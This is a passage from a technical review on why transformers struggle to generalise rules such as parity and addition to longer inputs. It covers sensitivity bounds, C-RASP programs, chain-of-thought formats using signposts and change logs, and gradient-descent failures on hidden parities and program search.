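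s(x, f) = ¼ · Σᵢ (f(x) − f(xⁱ))²,

and the average sensitivity asₙ(f) is the mean of s(x, f) over all 2ⁿ strings. A flip that changes the answer adds (2)²/4 = 1 to the sum. The squares allow the measure to cover functions with intermediate values too.

| Function | Average sensitivity | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 100 | 10,000 |
| Majority (are more than half the bits 1?) | about 0.8√n | 8 | 80 |
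| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the bits | 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Majority depends on all the bits, but flipping a single bit changes the output only when the vote is nearly tied, and most random strings are not that close to a tie. Each flip changes the mean by 2/n, which adds 1/n² to the sum, so the n flips together add 1/n.

Transformers learn majority well and generalise it to longer strings. Hahn and Rofin point out that parity is one majority nested inside another. The inner majority tests, at each 1 in the string, whether more than half of all the 1s have now appeared. The number of 1s is odd exactly when the answer is yes at more than half of them. With three 1s, the answer is yes at the second and third, which is a majority. With four, it is yes only at the third and fourth, which is not. Each majority has a sensitivity of about √n, and nesting them multiplies these sensitivities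 to give n. A rule can therefore be hard to learn even when a short program built from easily learned parts computes it.

### How many layers parity needs

Average sensitivity also shows that one layer is too few to compute parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that on inputs of n bits, a one-layer transformer's average sensitivity grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, while parity's is n. The bound holds because each head in a single layer outputs a ratio of two sums to which every bit contributes separately, and the rest of the layer combines these ratios by a formula whose size does not grow with the input.

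The theorem assumes that the part after attention stays the same size for all lengths, so it does not rule out the single-layer solutions for one fixed length. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, calculated how fast the layer must grow when a ratio of two polynomials processes the output of attention. If the polynomials have degree at most p and the layer has h heads, computing the parity of n bits requires h·p to be at least n/4, which is 250 for 1,000 bits. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that, in the layers it studies, k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1.

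Chiang and Cholak's construction shows that two layers are enough to compute parity, but it requires each position to know the length of the whole string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer transformer without this requirement. It uses ordinary softmax and no layer normalisation, and it also works when each position can see only earlier ones, as in most language models. Its positional encodings may grow with the position, whereas Hahn's K stays constant only if they remain bounded. The construction removes most doubts about whether a realistic transformer can express parity, but it does not explain why transformers have such trouble learning it.

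### Why small changes to the weights ruin parity

Hahn and Rofin first proved that a transformer needs something extreme inside it to compute a sensitive function. They define the blowup B(x) from the factors 1/√(variance + ε) by which layer normalisation enlarges vectors. For each layer, one takes the largest factor at any position and adds 1, and B(x) is the product over all layers. Their Corollary 5 states that

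C · E[B(x)²] ≥ asₙ(f)/√(n log n) − H/n.

Here E is the average over all strings of n bits, H is the number of attention heads per layer, and C is a constant that increases with the size of the weights. The inequality holds for any ε ≥ 0.

For parity, the first term on the right is √(n/log n), which grows about sevenfold between n = 100 and n = 10,000. Either the weights or the enlargement must therefore grow with the length of the string. The same term shrinks slowly for majority and quickly for the first bit and the mean, so the corollary does not require the weights or the enlargement to grow for these functions.

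The second result concerns what happens when the weights change slightly. Let T be a transformer with weights θ. Its sharpness is

L(ρ, n) = E (T with weights θ + Δ, applied to x, − T with weights θ, applied to x)²,

where E averages over all strings x of length n and over all changes Δ of size ρ to the weights. The positional encodings stay fixed. A large value means that the solution lies at the bottom of a narrow pit in the loss, where a step in almost any direction makes the answers much worse.

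Theorem 6 applies if the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the vectors have more than 12 entries for every layer. Writing d for the number of entries and D for the number of layers, it states that

lim(ρ → 0) liminf(n → ∞) L(ρ, n) ≥ liminf(n → ∞) asₙ(T)/(2n) − D·e^(−Ω(d)).

The last term becomes negligible in wide networks because Ω(d) grows at least in proportion to d. If the outputs are exactly −1 or 1, the 2 in the denominator disappears.

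A transformer that computes parity has asₙ(T) = n, so the right-hand side is 1 minus a negligible term. A network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers, has a mean squared error of 1. By this measure, changing the transformer's weights slightly is therefore at least about as harmful as making it output 0 for every input.

At any fixed length, a small enough change to the weights does little harm. But however small the change, it does this much damage on average beyond some length. For majority, the first bit and the mean, asₙ/n shrinks towards zero, so the theorem does not predict this fragility.

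The enlargement that Corollary 5 requires makes the transformer sensitive to small changes in its weights. Suppose the entries of a vector differ by about 0.0001 before layer normalisation, and these differences encode the parity. Layer normalisation enlarges them about 10,000 times. If a small change to the weights adds unrelated differences of about 0.01, the factor falls to about 100 and the parity signal becomes a hundred times weaker. The fragile weight in Chiang and Cholak's construction is one instance of this general problem.

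The theorem is about squared error, not exact-match accuracy. A damaged network would also have an error near 1 if its outputs all had the right sign but were close to zero, so the theorem alone does not prove that a damaged network's answers are wrong.

### Sharpness in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin tested these predictions by training transformers on the four functions at lengths from 4 to 30. They trained a separate network for each length, with ten random starts, and discarded the runs that failed to learn the function. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights and measured how much the outputs changed.

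Sharpness rose steadily with string length for parity, but for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. Networks trained on longer parity strings also had larger weights or more enlargement in layer normalisation, as Corollary 5 predicts.

These experiments show that transformers can learn parity at a single short length. At 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same time. Since the networks were already in narrow minima of the loss at these lengths, a slightly imperfect solution could fit the training strings and still fail on much longer ones.

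The preference for low sensitivity also affects which function a transformer learns when several fit the training examples. Hahn and Rofin generated random rules for strings of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings. On average, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true rules, and the difference was larger with fewer examples. New networks trained on the learned functions' answers for all the strings had less sharp solutions than networks trained on the true answers. A bias towards flat solutions would make the learned functions less sensitive, but the theorem describes only the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes through it.

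### How much average sensitivity explains

Hahn and Rofin's results describe what happens as the input length grows without limit and give little guidance at ordinary lengths. With ε = 0.00001, layer normalisation can enlarge a vector up to 316 times. Even with a single normalisation step and C as small as 1, Corollary 5 would not rule out parity on strings of 100 billion bits. The evidence for shorter strings comes from experiments, which stopped at length 30. The proofs also cover only single answers and transformers in which every position can attend to all the others, while in most language models each position can attend only to what came before.

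High sensitivity is a problem for transformers in particular. Recurrent networks easily learn parity, a highly sensitive function, because each step depends only on the current state and one new bit. Writing out intermediate steps gives a transformer the same advantage.

A function can also depend on several bits without causing this problem. The parity of three fixed positions, for example, has an average sensitivity of 3 at every input length, and Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which transformers learned such functions well. Finding which positions matter is a separate difficulty for gradient descent.

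In the path-star task, a model sees a graph with several arms leading out from a centre and must write out the arm that ends at a given node. Standard language models trained on this task pick the right arm no more often than chance. One conjecture was that they, too, fail because the answer is sensitive to the single token that names the end node, but *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) found little evidence for this. Models could learn the task on small graphs after modest changes to the training, such as hiding some of the earlier nodes in the arm. Without these changes, a model could predict almost every node by following one link from the node before it, so only the first node in the arm provided a training signal for learning to search.

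Low average sensitivity does not guarantee success on longer inputs. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of about 10 bits to report the first bit, the networks did barely better than guessing on strings of 1,000. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts dispersion, fixed this. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that the same change, at least when made in the first layer, would not make parity less fragile.

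Addition is another example. In a random binary sum, flipping either bit in a column always changes the answer's digit in that column. Flipping a bit m columns to the right changes that digit only if the carries pass the change along, which has probability 2^(−m). Adding up these probabilities gives an average sensitivity of less than 4, however long the numbers are. The average is low because long carries are rare, so it doesn't predict the sums on which the Neural GPUs failed.

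## Which rules can a transformer carry over to longer inputs?

Since 2023, researchers have used a test other than average sensitivity to predict length generalisation. They ask whether a short program can express the rule using only operations that a transformer can carry out in the same way at every input length.

### Programs that a transformer can run

RASP is a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Each line of a program either applies one operation to every position separately or, like an attention layer, lets each position select other positions and combine their values. RASP has no loops, because a loop over the input would need more steps for longer inputs, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

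*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* introduced RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP meant to allow only programs that transformers can learn. The main restriction is that a program can compare two positions or step from one to the next, but cannot do other arithmetic on them, such as finding the middle of the input. A positional encoding that supports this arithmetic for inputs of 20 symbols may not support it for inputs of 50.

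The paper conjectures that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program computes the rule at every length. The conjecture also requires the training data to be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. It is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. The paper does not claim that the trained weights implement that program line by line.

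One test task is counting from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this by writing the first number, then repeatedly adding the next one until it reaches the end number. None of these steps depends on how long the sequence is. Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly up to length 150.

The researchers found short RASP-L programs for four tasks: counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string in which no symbol repeats. Transformers generalised well on all four. The researchers found no short program for addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols, and transformers failed on longer inputs in these tasks. On addition and parity, transformers did no better than chance once the input was five tokens longer than in training.

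In the two copying tasks, networks trained on up to 40 distinct symbols copied 50 perfectly, while networks trained on strings made from only two different symbols failed on longer ones. When no symbol repeats, as in "a c d b", a network can look in the original string for the last symbol it wrote, then write the one after it. In "a b a a b", an "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by "a", so the network has to keep track of its position.

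Even a rule with a short RASP-L program may not carry over to longer inputs if the training data isn't varied. When all the training sequences for counting had the same length, the networks did not generalise at all. Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, but Gatmiry and colleagues trained their sorting networks on lists of a single length, and only some could sort longer lists.

A weakness of the conjecture was that RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a rule had no program in it. A researcher who failed to find a program might have missed one that existed.

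### Programs that count

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a precisely defined language introduced by Yang and Chiang. At each position, a C-RASP program can check the symbol, count the positions so far that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare counts. It can also combine conditions with "and" and "not".

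Three lines are enough to decide whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros:

ones(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 1

zeros(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 0

answer(i) = "yes" if zeros(i) + 1 ≤ ones(i), otherwise "no"

The program's final answer is the one at the last position. For 10110 it is "yes":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
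| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Zeros so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

An attention head that attends equally to all positions so far computes the share of ones and the share of zeros. The symbol with the larger count always has the larger share, so the same comparison works at every length.

Programs can also count positions that meet a condition on other counts. To check whether brackets balance, a program marks every position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. The brackets balance if no positions are marked and the two totals are equal.

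A version of C-RASP for transformers with positional encodings also lets a program test whether a position belongs to a repeating pattern, such as the even positions, and look at symbols a fixed distance back. With the first addition, the program can tell whether a string of only a's has an even length. It still cannot compute parity, because zeros may separate the ones, so a 1's position does not determine how many 1s came before it.

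Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, even with both additions. They proved the same for a simple version of the flip-flop task, in which the program must decide whether the last letter other than "e" was a "b". A program can count the a's and b's, but the counts do not determine which came last.

### An idealised learner

Huang and colleagues also proved that a C-RASP program for a task guarantees length generalisation, but only for a hypothetical learner. For each length n, this learner chooses a transformer that can read up to n symbols and gives the right answer on every input of up to n/2 symbols. The transformer may use the distances between positions but not the positions themselves, so it must work the same way wherever the input begins.

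Many transformers meet these conditions. The learner picks one whose penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the precision of the numbers and the size of the weights. It also rises when distant positions attend to each other because of where they are rather than which symbols they hold. Such attention could cause errors on longer inputs, since those positions may never have occurred together in training.

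The theorem states that, for any rule with a C-RASP program, there is some length N₀ beyond which the learner always generalises to inputs twice as long as those it was fitted to. If n is greater than N₀, every transformer it chooses by fitting inputs of up to n/2 symbols is right on all inputs of up to n symbols. The proof uses the fact that the penalty stays bounded, which means the chosen transformers can implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, so once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by each of them, only correct algorithms remain.

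The full theorem also has a converse, but it concerns "limit transformers" instead of C-RASP programs. A limit transformer is an idealised single transformer that works at every length and uses positions only in repeating or local ways. The learner reliably succeeds, with a bounded penalty, exactly when a limit transformer can compute the rule. Every C-RASP program has an equivalent limit transformer, but nobody has shown the reverse. The lack of a C-RASP program for parity therefore does not by itself prove that the learner must fail on it.

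Huang and colleagues showed directly that limit transformers cannot perform copying or addition. They imagined giving the first half of an input to Alice and the second half to Bob. Bob can compute everything a limit transformer would compute in his half if Alice sends him just a fixed number of totals, which takes a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

If each half has 1,000 bits, a total takes about 10 bits, so 20 totals take about 200. Bob needs all 1,000 of Alice's bits to check whether his half is an exact copy of hers. A larger fixed number of totals would be enough at this length but not at every length, because the size of a total grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. This argument does not apply to parity, because Alice could send Bob the parity of her half in a single bit.

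### How well the programs predict experiments

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150 symbols. They counted an answer as correct only if the output was right at every step. They chose the training settings partly by accuracy on inputs of up to 100 symbols, so the results on inputs longer than 100 symbols are the fairest test.

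The tests covered eight algorithmic tasks, many of them from the earlier RASP-L study, and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Thirteen of the languages have a C-RASP program, and the other four provably have none. The transformers generalised to longer inputs on the 13 and failed on the four. The results on the algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. Programs that made no use of position also predicted success for transformers without positional encodings.

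This is strong evidence that the form of the rule matters, since the usual measures of a language's complexity predicted these results much less well. LSTMs did well on all 17 languages, so the failures were specific to the transformer. But the longest test inputs were only three times as long as the longest training inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* observes that, in experiments of this kind, accuracy always declines once the inputs are long enough.

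The theorem does not explain why ordinary training succeeded on these tasks, because it describes an idealised learner that perfectly fits every input up to a certain length and finds a solution with almost the lowest possible penalty. A model trained by gradient descent is trained on only a sample of inputs and is not guaranteed to reach the best solution. Ordinary training also lacks the penalty on attention between distant positions, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard random starting weights tend to keep this attention small when the vectors are long.

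The transformers in the proof differ from real ones too. They multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which also helped Chiang and Cholak's networks output the first bit. They have no layer normalisation and can use neurons whose output jumps from 0 to 1.

### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem also gives no way to calculate N₀, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows that, in general, no such calculation is possible. If we know a limit on the size of the right C-RASP program, only finitely many programs fall within that limit. There must therefore be a length such that any two of them that compute different rules disagree on at least one string no longer than that. A learner that saw every string up to that length would be certain to find the right rule. The paper proves that no algorithm can calculate such a length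 from the size limit, even for programs that use only two levels of counting.

The proof uses polynomial equations for which one seeks whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. A C-RASP program can check a proposed solution if a string represents each number by how often a letter appears. The difficult step is multiplication. For 3 × 2 = 6, the string is

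xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

The string has three x's, two small y's and six small z's. At each small y, the program checks that the small z's so far outnumber the capital Z's by the number of x's. At each capital Y, it checks that the numbers of small and capital z's so far are equal. Together with checks on the order of the letters, these checks force each block of small z's to be as long as the block of x's. The number of small z's is therefore the number of x's times the number of small y's.

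Such checks can be combined into a program that accepts some string if the equation has a solution and accepts none if it does not. Suppose an algorithm could compare this program with one that rejects everything and calculate a string length by which the two must differ, if they differ at all. Running the program on all strings up to that length would then show whether the equation has a solution. That would contradict Matiyasevich's result.

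The required training length must therefore grow faster than any function an algorithm can compute. This applies to the worst programs of each size, and ordinary rules may need much less. The paper cites a result by Chen and colleagues that for programs with one level of counting, such as the one for majority, the necessary length grows only with the square of the largest constant in the program. The paper offers its own result as one reason why length generalisation fails in practice, but the result does not show that addition or any other familiar rule needs impossibly long training inputs.

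A bound on the necessary training length does exist for transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision, including those inside attention. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and some rules require training strings this long. For example, one rule accepts strings with at least 2^p a's. With p = 20, a learner that never sees a string with more than a million a's cannot distinguish this rule from one that rejects every string. However, these transformers can count only up to a fixed threshold, so they cannot even compute majority at every length.

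*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the exponential bound to a polynomial one by measuring the length of strings after compression. A string of a million a's, for example, has a short compressed description. The paper describes C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalisation so far, but points out that the lack of a computable bound leads to paradoxes. For example, C-RASP can predict success on a rule even if success would require impossibly long training inputs.

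### A few long examples or many short ones

Real training uses only a sample of strings, so the number of examples matters as well as their length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derived a generalisation bound that includes both. It covers transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings, trained on random strings.

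The proof uses a machine with finitely many states to track whether the learned transformer and the correct one, reading the same string, have disagreed yet. Once the machine leaves a state, it never returns to it. If it can change state at most C times, two transformers that agree on every string of up to C symbols must also agree on all longer strings.

For N random training strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s letters, with high probability,

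error on longer strings ≤ constant / (N · a(K)),

where a(K) is the probability that at least C of K random events occur, if each has probability 1/s. The constant depends on the sizes of the two transformers and on how certain the guarantee should be.

If K is less than C, then a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee, however many training strings there are. At K = C, the bound requires very many strings, because a(K) is only s^(−C). For s = 2 and C = 20, a(K) is about one in a million at K = 20 and 56% at K = 40, so doubling the length reduces the required number of strings by a factor of about 590,000. Much longer strings bring little more benefit, because a(K) cannot exceed 1.

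In one of the experiments, for example, the network had to detect whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. A string of fewer than 15 letters never does. A random string of 15 letters does about once in 335,000, and one of 75 letters does 92% of the time. A few long strings therefore provide more examples of strings that contain every letter than a huge number of short ones.

Henry and colleagues tested their predictions with ordinary gradient descent on this task and two others. They kept only the runs that classified every training string correctly. With longer training strings, the networks needed far fewer examples to reach good accuracy at five times the training length. More complex rules required longer training strings and more of them. Network size made relatively little difference.

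Engineers cannot use the bound to choose the length of training strings, because its constants are far too large at ordinary precision. The bound also limits the error only on random long strings. A network could satisfy it and still fail on a pattern that random strings almost never contain, like the long carries on which Neural GPUs failed.

### The limit on chains of thought

Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Parity is in TC0. Tracking five objects through a series of swaps and evaluating nested formulas of true and false values are probably not, though nobody has proved this.

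With a chain of thought, a transformer can in principle simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one cell at a time on an unlimited tape and can carry out any procedure an ordinary computer can. But the proofs show only that suitable weights exist. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which of these computations would carry over to chains longer than those in training.

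They proved that if a C-RASP program can generate the chain of thought from a fixed, finite alphabet, the problem it solves must be in TC0, however long the chain is. This is because everything the program does after reading the input depends on a fixed number of totals. With 10 totals, an input of N symbols allows at most (N + 1)^10 combinations, which is polynomial in N. A TC0 circuit can calculate the totals and look up the final answer in a table with one entry per combination, without reproducing the intermediate steps.

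For problems outside TC0, Huang and colleagues' learner therefore cannot guarantee that a chain of thought will work at every longer length. For each such problem, there is some relation between training and test length for which the learner keeps failing, however long the training inputs become. Kraus and colleagues proved this for transformers with learned positional encodings or none, and they expect it to hold for two other common kinds of encoding. The theorem does not rule out a real network generalising to inputs two or ten times longer than those in training.

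### A parity trace that only needs counting

Parity is in TC0, so the barrier does not rule out a chain of thought for it, but the format of the chain still matters. In the obvious format, the network writes the running parity for each bit. For 1101, it writes O E E O, where O is odd and E is even. To write the third letter, it must find the third bit of the input, and in longer strings the positions it must match are farther apart.

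Kraus and colleagues' format records only changes. It starts with E and writes a new letter for every 1, skipping the zeros. For 1101, the trace is E O E O, followed by a separator, the answer O and an end marker. At each step, a C-RASP program compares the number of letters written with the number of ones in the input:

| Letters written so far | Number of letters | Ones in the input | What comes next |
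|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | E |
| E | 1 | 3 | O |
| E O | 2 | 3 | E |
| E O E | 3 | 3 | O |
| E O E O | 4 | 3 | separator |

While there are no more letters than ones, the program writes the opposite of the last letter. Once there is one more letter than ones, it writes the separator, copies the letter just before it and stops. The program doesn't need to work out which bit it has reached.

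### Signposts and logs of changes

Simulating an arbitrary Turing machine is harder because the machine can return to any cell of its tape, and the network has to find the right one. As when copying a string with repeated symbols, many places in the text can look alike, and the distance to the right one grows with the input.

Even when the network can identify the cell, it must still find the last value written there. A C-RASP program can count how often the machine wrote each value, but the counts do not depend on the order. Writing 0, 0, 1 gives the same counts as writing 0, 1, 0, but the cell ends up holding 1 after the first sequence and 0 after the second. Transformers have the same difficulty with flip-flop strings.

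Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem by placing a unique token, called a signpost, after each input symbol. The signpost serves as the address of the symbol's tape cell, so the network can find earlier references to that cell, however far back, by looking for the same token. Zhou and colleagues had similarly used letters to label the digits in their addition problems, and the signpost result helps explain why such labels work.

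The solution to the second problem is to record changes rather than values. Each simulated step adds four tokens to the chain: the machine's current state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator, and either "keep" or a change such as "0 to 1". For every symbol, the network can calculate a balance for that cell:

balance = 1 if the cell started with this symbol, otherwise 0, plus the changes into it, minus the changes out of it

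The current symbol has a balance of 1 and every other symbol has a balance of 0, so the order of the changes no longer matters. For example, if a cell starts at 0, changes to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again, the balance for 1 is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 and the balance for 0 is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

With both devices, an extended form of C-RASP that can match signposts can simulate any Turing machine. The chain's length grows only in proportion to the input length plus the number of steps the machine takes. The same kind of idealised learner is then guaranteed to generalise if the supply of signposts is unlimited. Numbering the cells with ordinary digits would not overcome the TC0 barrier, because digits still come from a finite alphabet.

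A real model has a fixed vocabulary, but it can also read only a limited amount of text. If that limit is N tokens, N/2 signposts are enough, since each is paired with an input symbol. Every signpost must appear in training, so Kraus and colleagues start the numbering at a random point in each example. A greater difficulty is that most real problems do not come with a tape, so someone has to decide what to label and which changes to record.

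### Tests of the two formats

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on three tasks with inputs of up to 30 steps or symbols, then tested them on inputs up to twice as long. On the parity task, networks trained to record only changes generalised well to inputs twice as long as those in training, while networks trained to write the parity after every bit failed.

In the second task, the network tracked five objects through a series of swaps. With signposts alone, it generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a log of changes improved its accuracy further. At the end of each trace, the network located each object by comparing how often that object had entered and left each place.

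In a simpler version with only two kinds of object, the researchers could see which errors each device prevented. Signposts greatly reduced copying errors, such as choosing the wrong pair of places to swap. On longer inputs, most of the remaining errors came from updating the objects incorrectly after copying the swap correctly. These errors stayed rare when the network also kept a log of changes. This supports the theory better than the overall scores do, because each device reduced the kind of error it was designed to prevent.

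The third task was to evaluate formulas such as "(NOT true) AND false". Signposts helped here too, but besides labelling the symbols, they numbered the parts of the formula in the order the network should evaluate them and gave each operator the numbers of the parts it applied to. The researchers had therefore already worked out some of the formula's structure for the network.

These results also show what the formats can achieve under favourable conditions. Kraus and colleagues tried seven random seeds and three training settings for each task and format, and reported the best three runs, chosen partly for their accuracy on inputs longer than those in training. On the swapping task, they also gave extra weight to errors on signposts and other important tokens. When they increased the training length for this task to 50, only one network generalised to longer inputs, and they suspect the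 others needed more training.

The researchers then tried the formats on three existing language models, Qwen 2.5, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3, which have 7, 24 and 70 billion weights respectively. They gave each model five worked examples and used ordinary numbers as signposts. Signposts generally improved accuracy on formulas and swaps of length 10 to 30, especially on longer ones. Without signposts, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing on long problems because they did not follow the required format.

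In the last experiment, the models read a list of variable assignments and had to give the final values without a chain of thought. All three models did much better when each reassignment had a comment with the old and new values, such as "node_a: 9 -> 0". The models may have used this record of changes, but the comments also repeated each new value, and the repetition alone could have helped.

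## Why does training settle on a solution that fails when a correct one exists?

Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights that make a transformer compute parity at every length, but in their experiments training never produced such weights. Failures like this may occur because the gradient carries too little information about the rule, or because the network's inductive bias favours functions that a programmer would not call simple. The training objective may also fail to reward the exact rule, in which case even a perfect optimiser would reach a different solution.

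### Gradients that hardly depend on the rule

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) trained a network to predict the parity of a hidden, randomly chosen subset of the d input bits, meaning whether the number of ones in that subset was odd or even. The network had a layer of 10d ReLU neurons, more than enough to represent the parity of any subset. Learning became harder as d grew, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

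The examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not. If the string 1011 has the answer "odd", then v₁ + v₃ + v₄ must be odd. Each example gives one such equation, and 40 random examples are enough to determine which of 30 positions belong to the subset with probability above 99.9%. A computer can solve the equations almost instantly by elimination.

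Gradient descent depends on partial progress towards a solution reducing the loss, and with hidden parities it does so very little. For example, the parity of positions 1, 2 and 3 matches the parity of positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 when bit 4 is 0 and differs when bit 4 is 1, so the two agree on exactly half of all strings. The same is true of the parities of any two different subsets, so a guess that is wrong about a single position scores no better than a random one.

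The same fact limits the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the correct parity, written as 1 or −1. With a loss of ½(p(x) − h(x))², averaged over all strings, the gradient is

E[p(x)·∇p(x)] − E[h(x)·∇p(x)].

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. It measures how strongly the parity correlates with ∇p, the rates at which the output changes with each weight. There are 2^d parities, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. For such functions, the squared correlations with ∇p add up to at most G², where G² is a bound on the mean squared size of ∇p. Averaging over all the parities gives

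variance of the gradient across hidden subsets ≤ G²/2^d.

For 30 bits, the gradient for one subset therefore typically differs from the average over all subsets by at most G/2^15, or about G/33,000. For 48 bits, the bound is about 0.00000006 G, close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers common in training. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network has the same problem unless its G is enormous.

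This does not explain why transformers fail on ordinary parity because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, the difficulty comes from the random choice of subset. The parity of the whole string is a single known function, and a suitable LSTM can learn it. The small variance also does not prove that gradient descent must fail on hidden subsets. According to *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The paper also conjectures that gradient descent could learn the parity in polynomial time from carefully chosen starting weights, even if they were chosen without knowledge of the subset.

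Hidden parity also differs from most of the failures in this report, because a network trained on a hidden parity learns nothing useful, whereas the networks that failed on long sums had learned to add short ones. Weak gradients can explain such partial success only if the training signal is strong for one part of a task and weak for another.

A second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows how much the signal can depend on how a task is divided. Each input consisted of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the answer was the parity of the slopes. One part of the network scored each image, and another combined the scores. When the researchers trained the network only on the final answer, it learned the task for one or two images and failed completely for three. When they also trained the first part on the slope of each line, the network quickly learned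 the task for every number of images they tried.

The network without slope labels trained for 20,000 steps, and the one with them for only 2,500. Without slope labels, the useful part of the gradient at the start of training became extremely small relative to its random variation between examples once there were three images. Both networks had the same architecture, which could represent the correct solution, but training on the final answer alone gave almost no guidance on how to read a slope.

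### Stuck between programs

Gradient descent can also fail when the gradient is informative at first, because it may reach a point where the gradient is zero although much better solutions exist elsewhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not think such points caused the failures in their experiments, but they do cause trouble when gradient descent searches directly for a program.

*TerpreT* (Gaunt et al., 2016) compared gradient descent with discrete search on the same problems. Each problem described a simple machine, such as a circuit with unspecified gates, and the method had to fill in the missing program from at most 16 examples. For gradient descent, each choice in the program became a set of probabilities over the options. A gate could begin as a mixture of AND, OR and other options, and training would ideally shift all the probability to the right one. The discrete methods turned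 the examples into exact constraints and searched for a program that satisfied them.

Sketch, one of the discrete methods, solved all 12 tasks within the four-hour limit. Gradient descent found a correct program at least once for only six of them, even with many random starts and settings. The table compares gradient descent with Sketch and another solver, Z3, on four tasks.

| Task | Gradient descent, best settings | Gradient descent, all settings | Z3 | Sketch |
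|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert bits (Turing machine) | 100% of runs | 51% of runs | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Subtract 1 in binary (Turing machine) | 25% | 2% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Add two bits and a carry (circuit) | 0% | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Add two 2-bit numbers (circuit) | 0% | 0% | 174 s | 355 s |

The third task is one column of binary addition. Its eight examples cover every combination of the two bits and the carry. Because there were no unseen cases, the failure was in gradient descent's search for a program that fits the examples.

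Gaunt and colleagues used a puzzle called the Parity Chain to study how this happens. In a ring of K bits, the first bit is 0 and every two neighbours have even parity. Neighbours must therefore be equal, so every bit is 0. Anyone can solve the puzzle by going around the ring, but gradient descent succeeded less and less often as the ring grew:

| Bits in the ring | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
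| Plain gradient descent | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best settings found | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |

The longer version of the paper, also titled *TerpreT* (2016), explains why. Gradient descent adjusts the probability that each bit is 1. Suppose a run of bits has settled at 1 and the rest at 0. A bit at the edge of the run lies between a 0 and a 1. Moving it towards either neighbour makes it match the other less well, so it stays at 50%. A bit at 50% matches its neighbour half the time whatever the neighbour's value is, so changing the neighbour does not reduce the loss on that pair, and the whole arrangement stays as it is. A ring of K bits has at least 2^((K−1)/2) such arrangements, which is more than 10^19 for 128 bits.

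These results may overstate the difficulty for ordinary networks. Gaunt and colleagues searched among explicit programs, while a large network has many more weights and may be able to avoid such obstacles. The discrete methods also had an advantage, because people had already defined a small language in which the right program was short. The comparison covers only how well each method searches, and a method that always finds a solution that fits the training examples could still choose the wrong one.

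### Different kinds of simplicity

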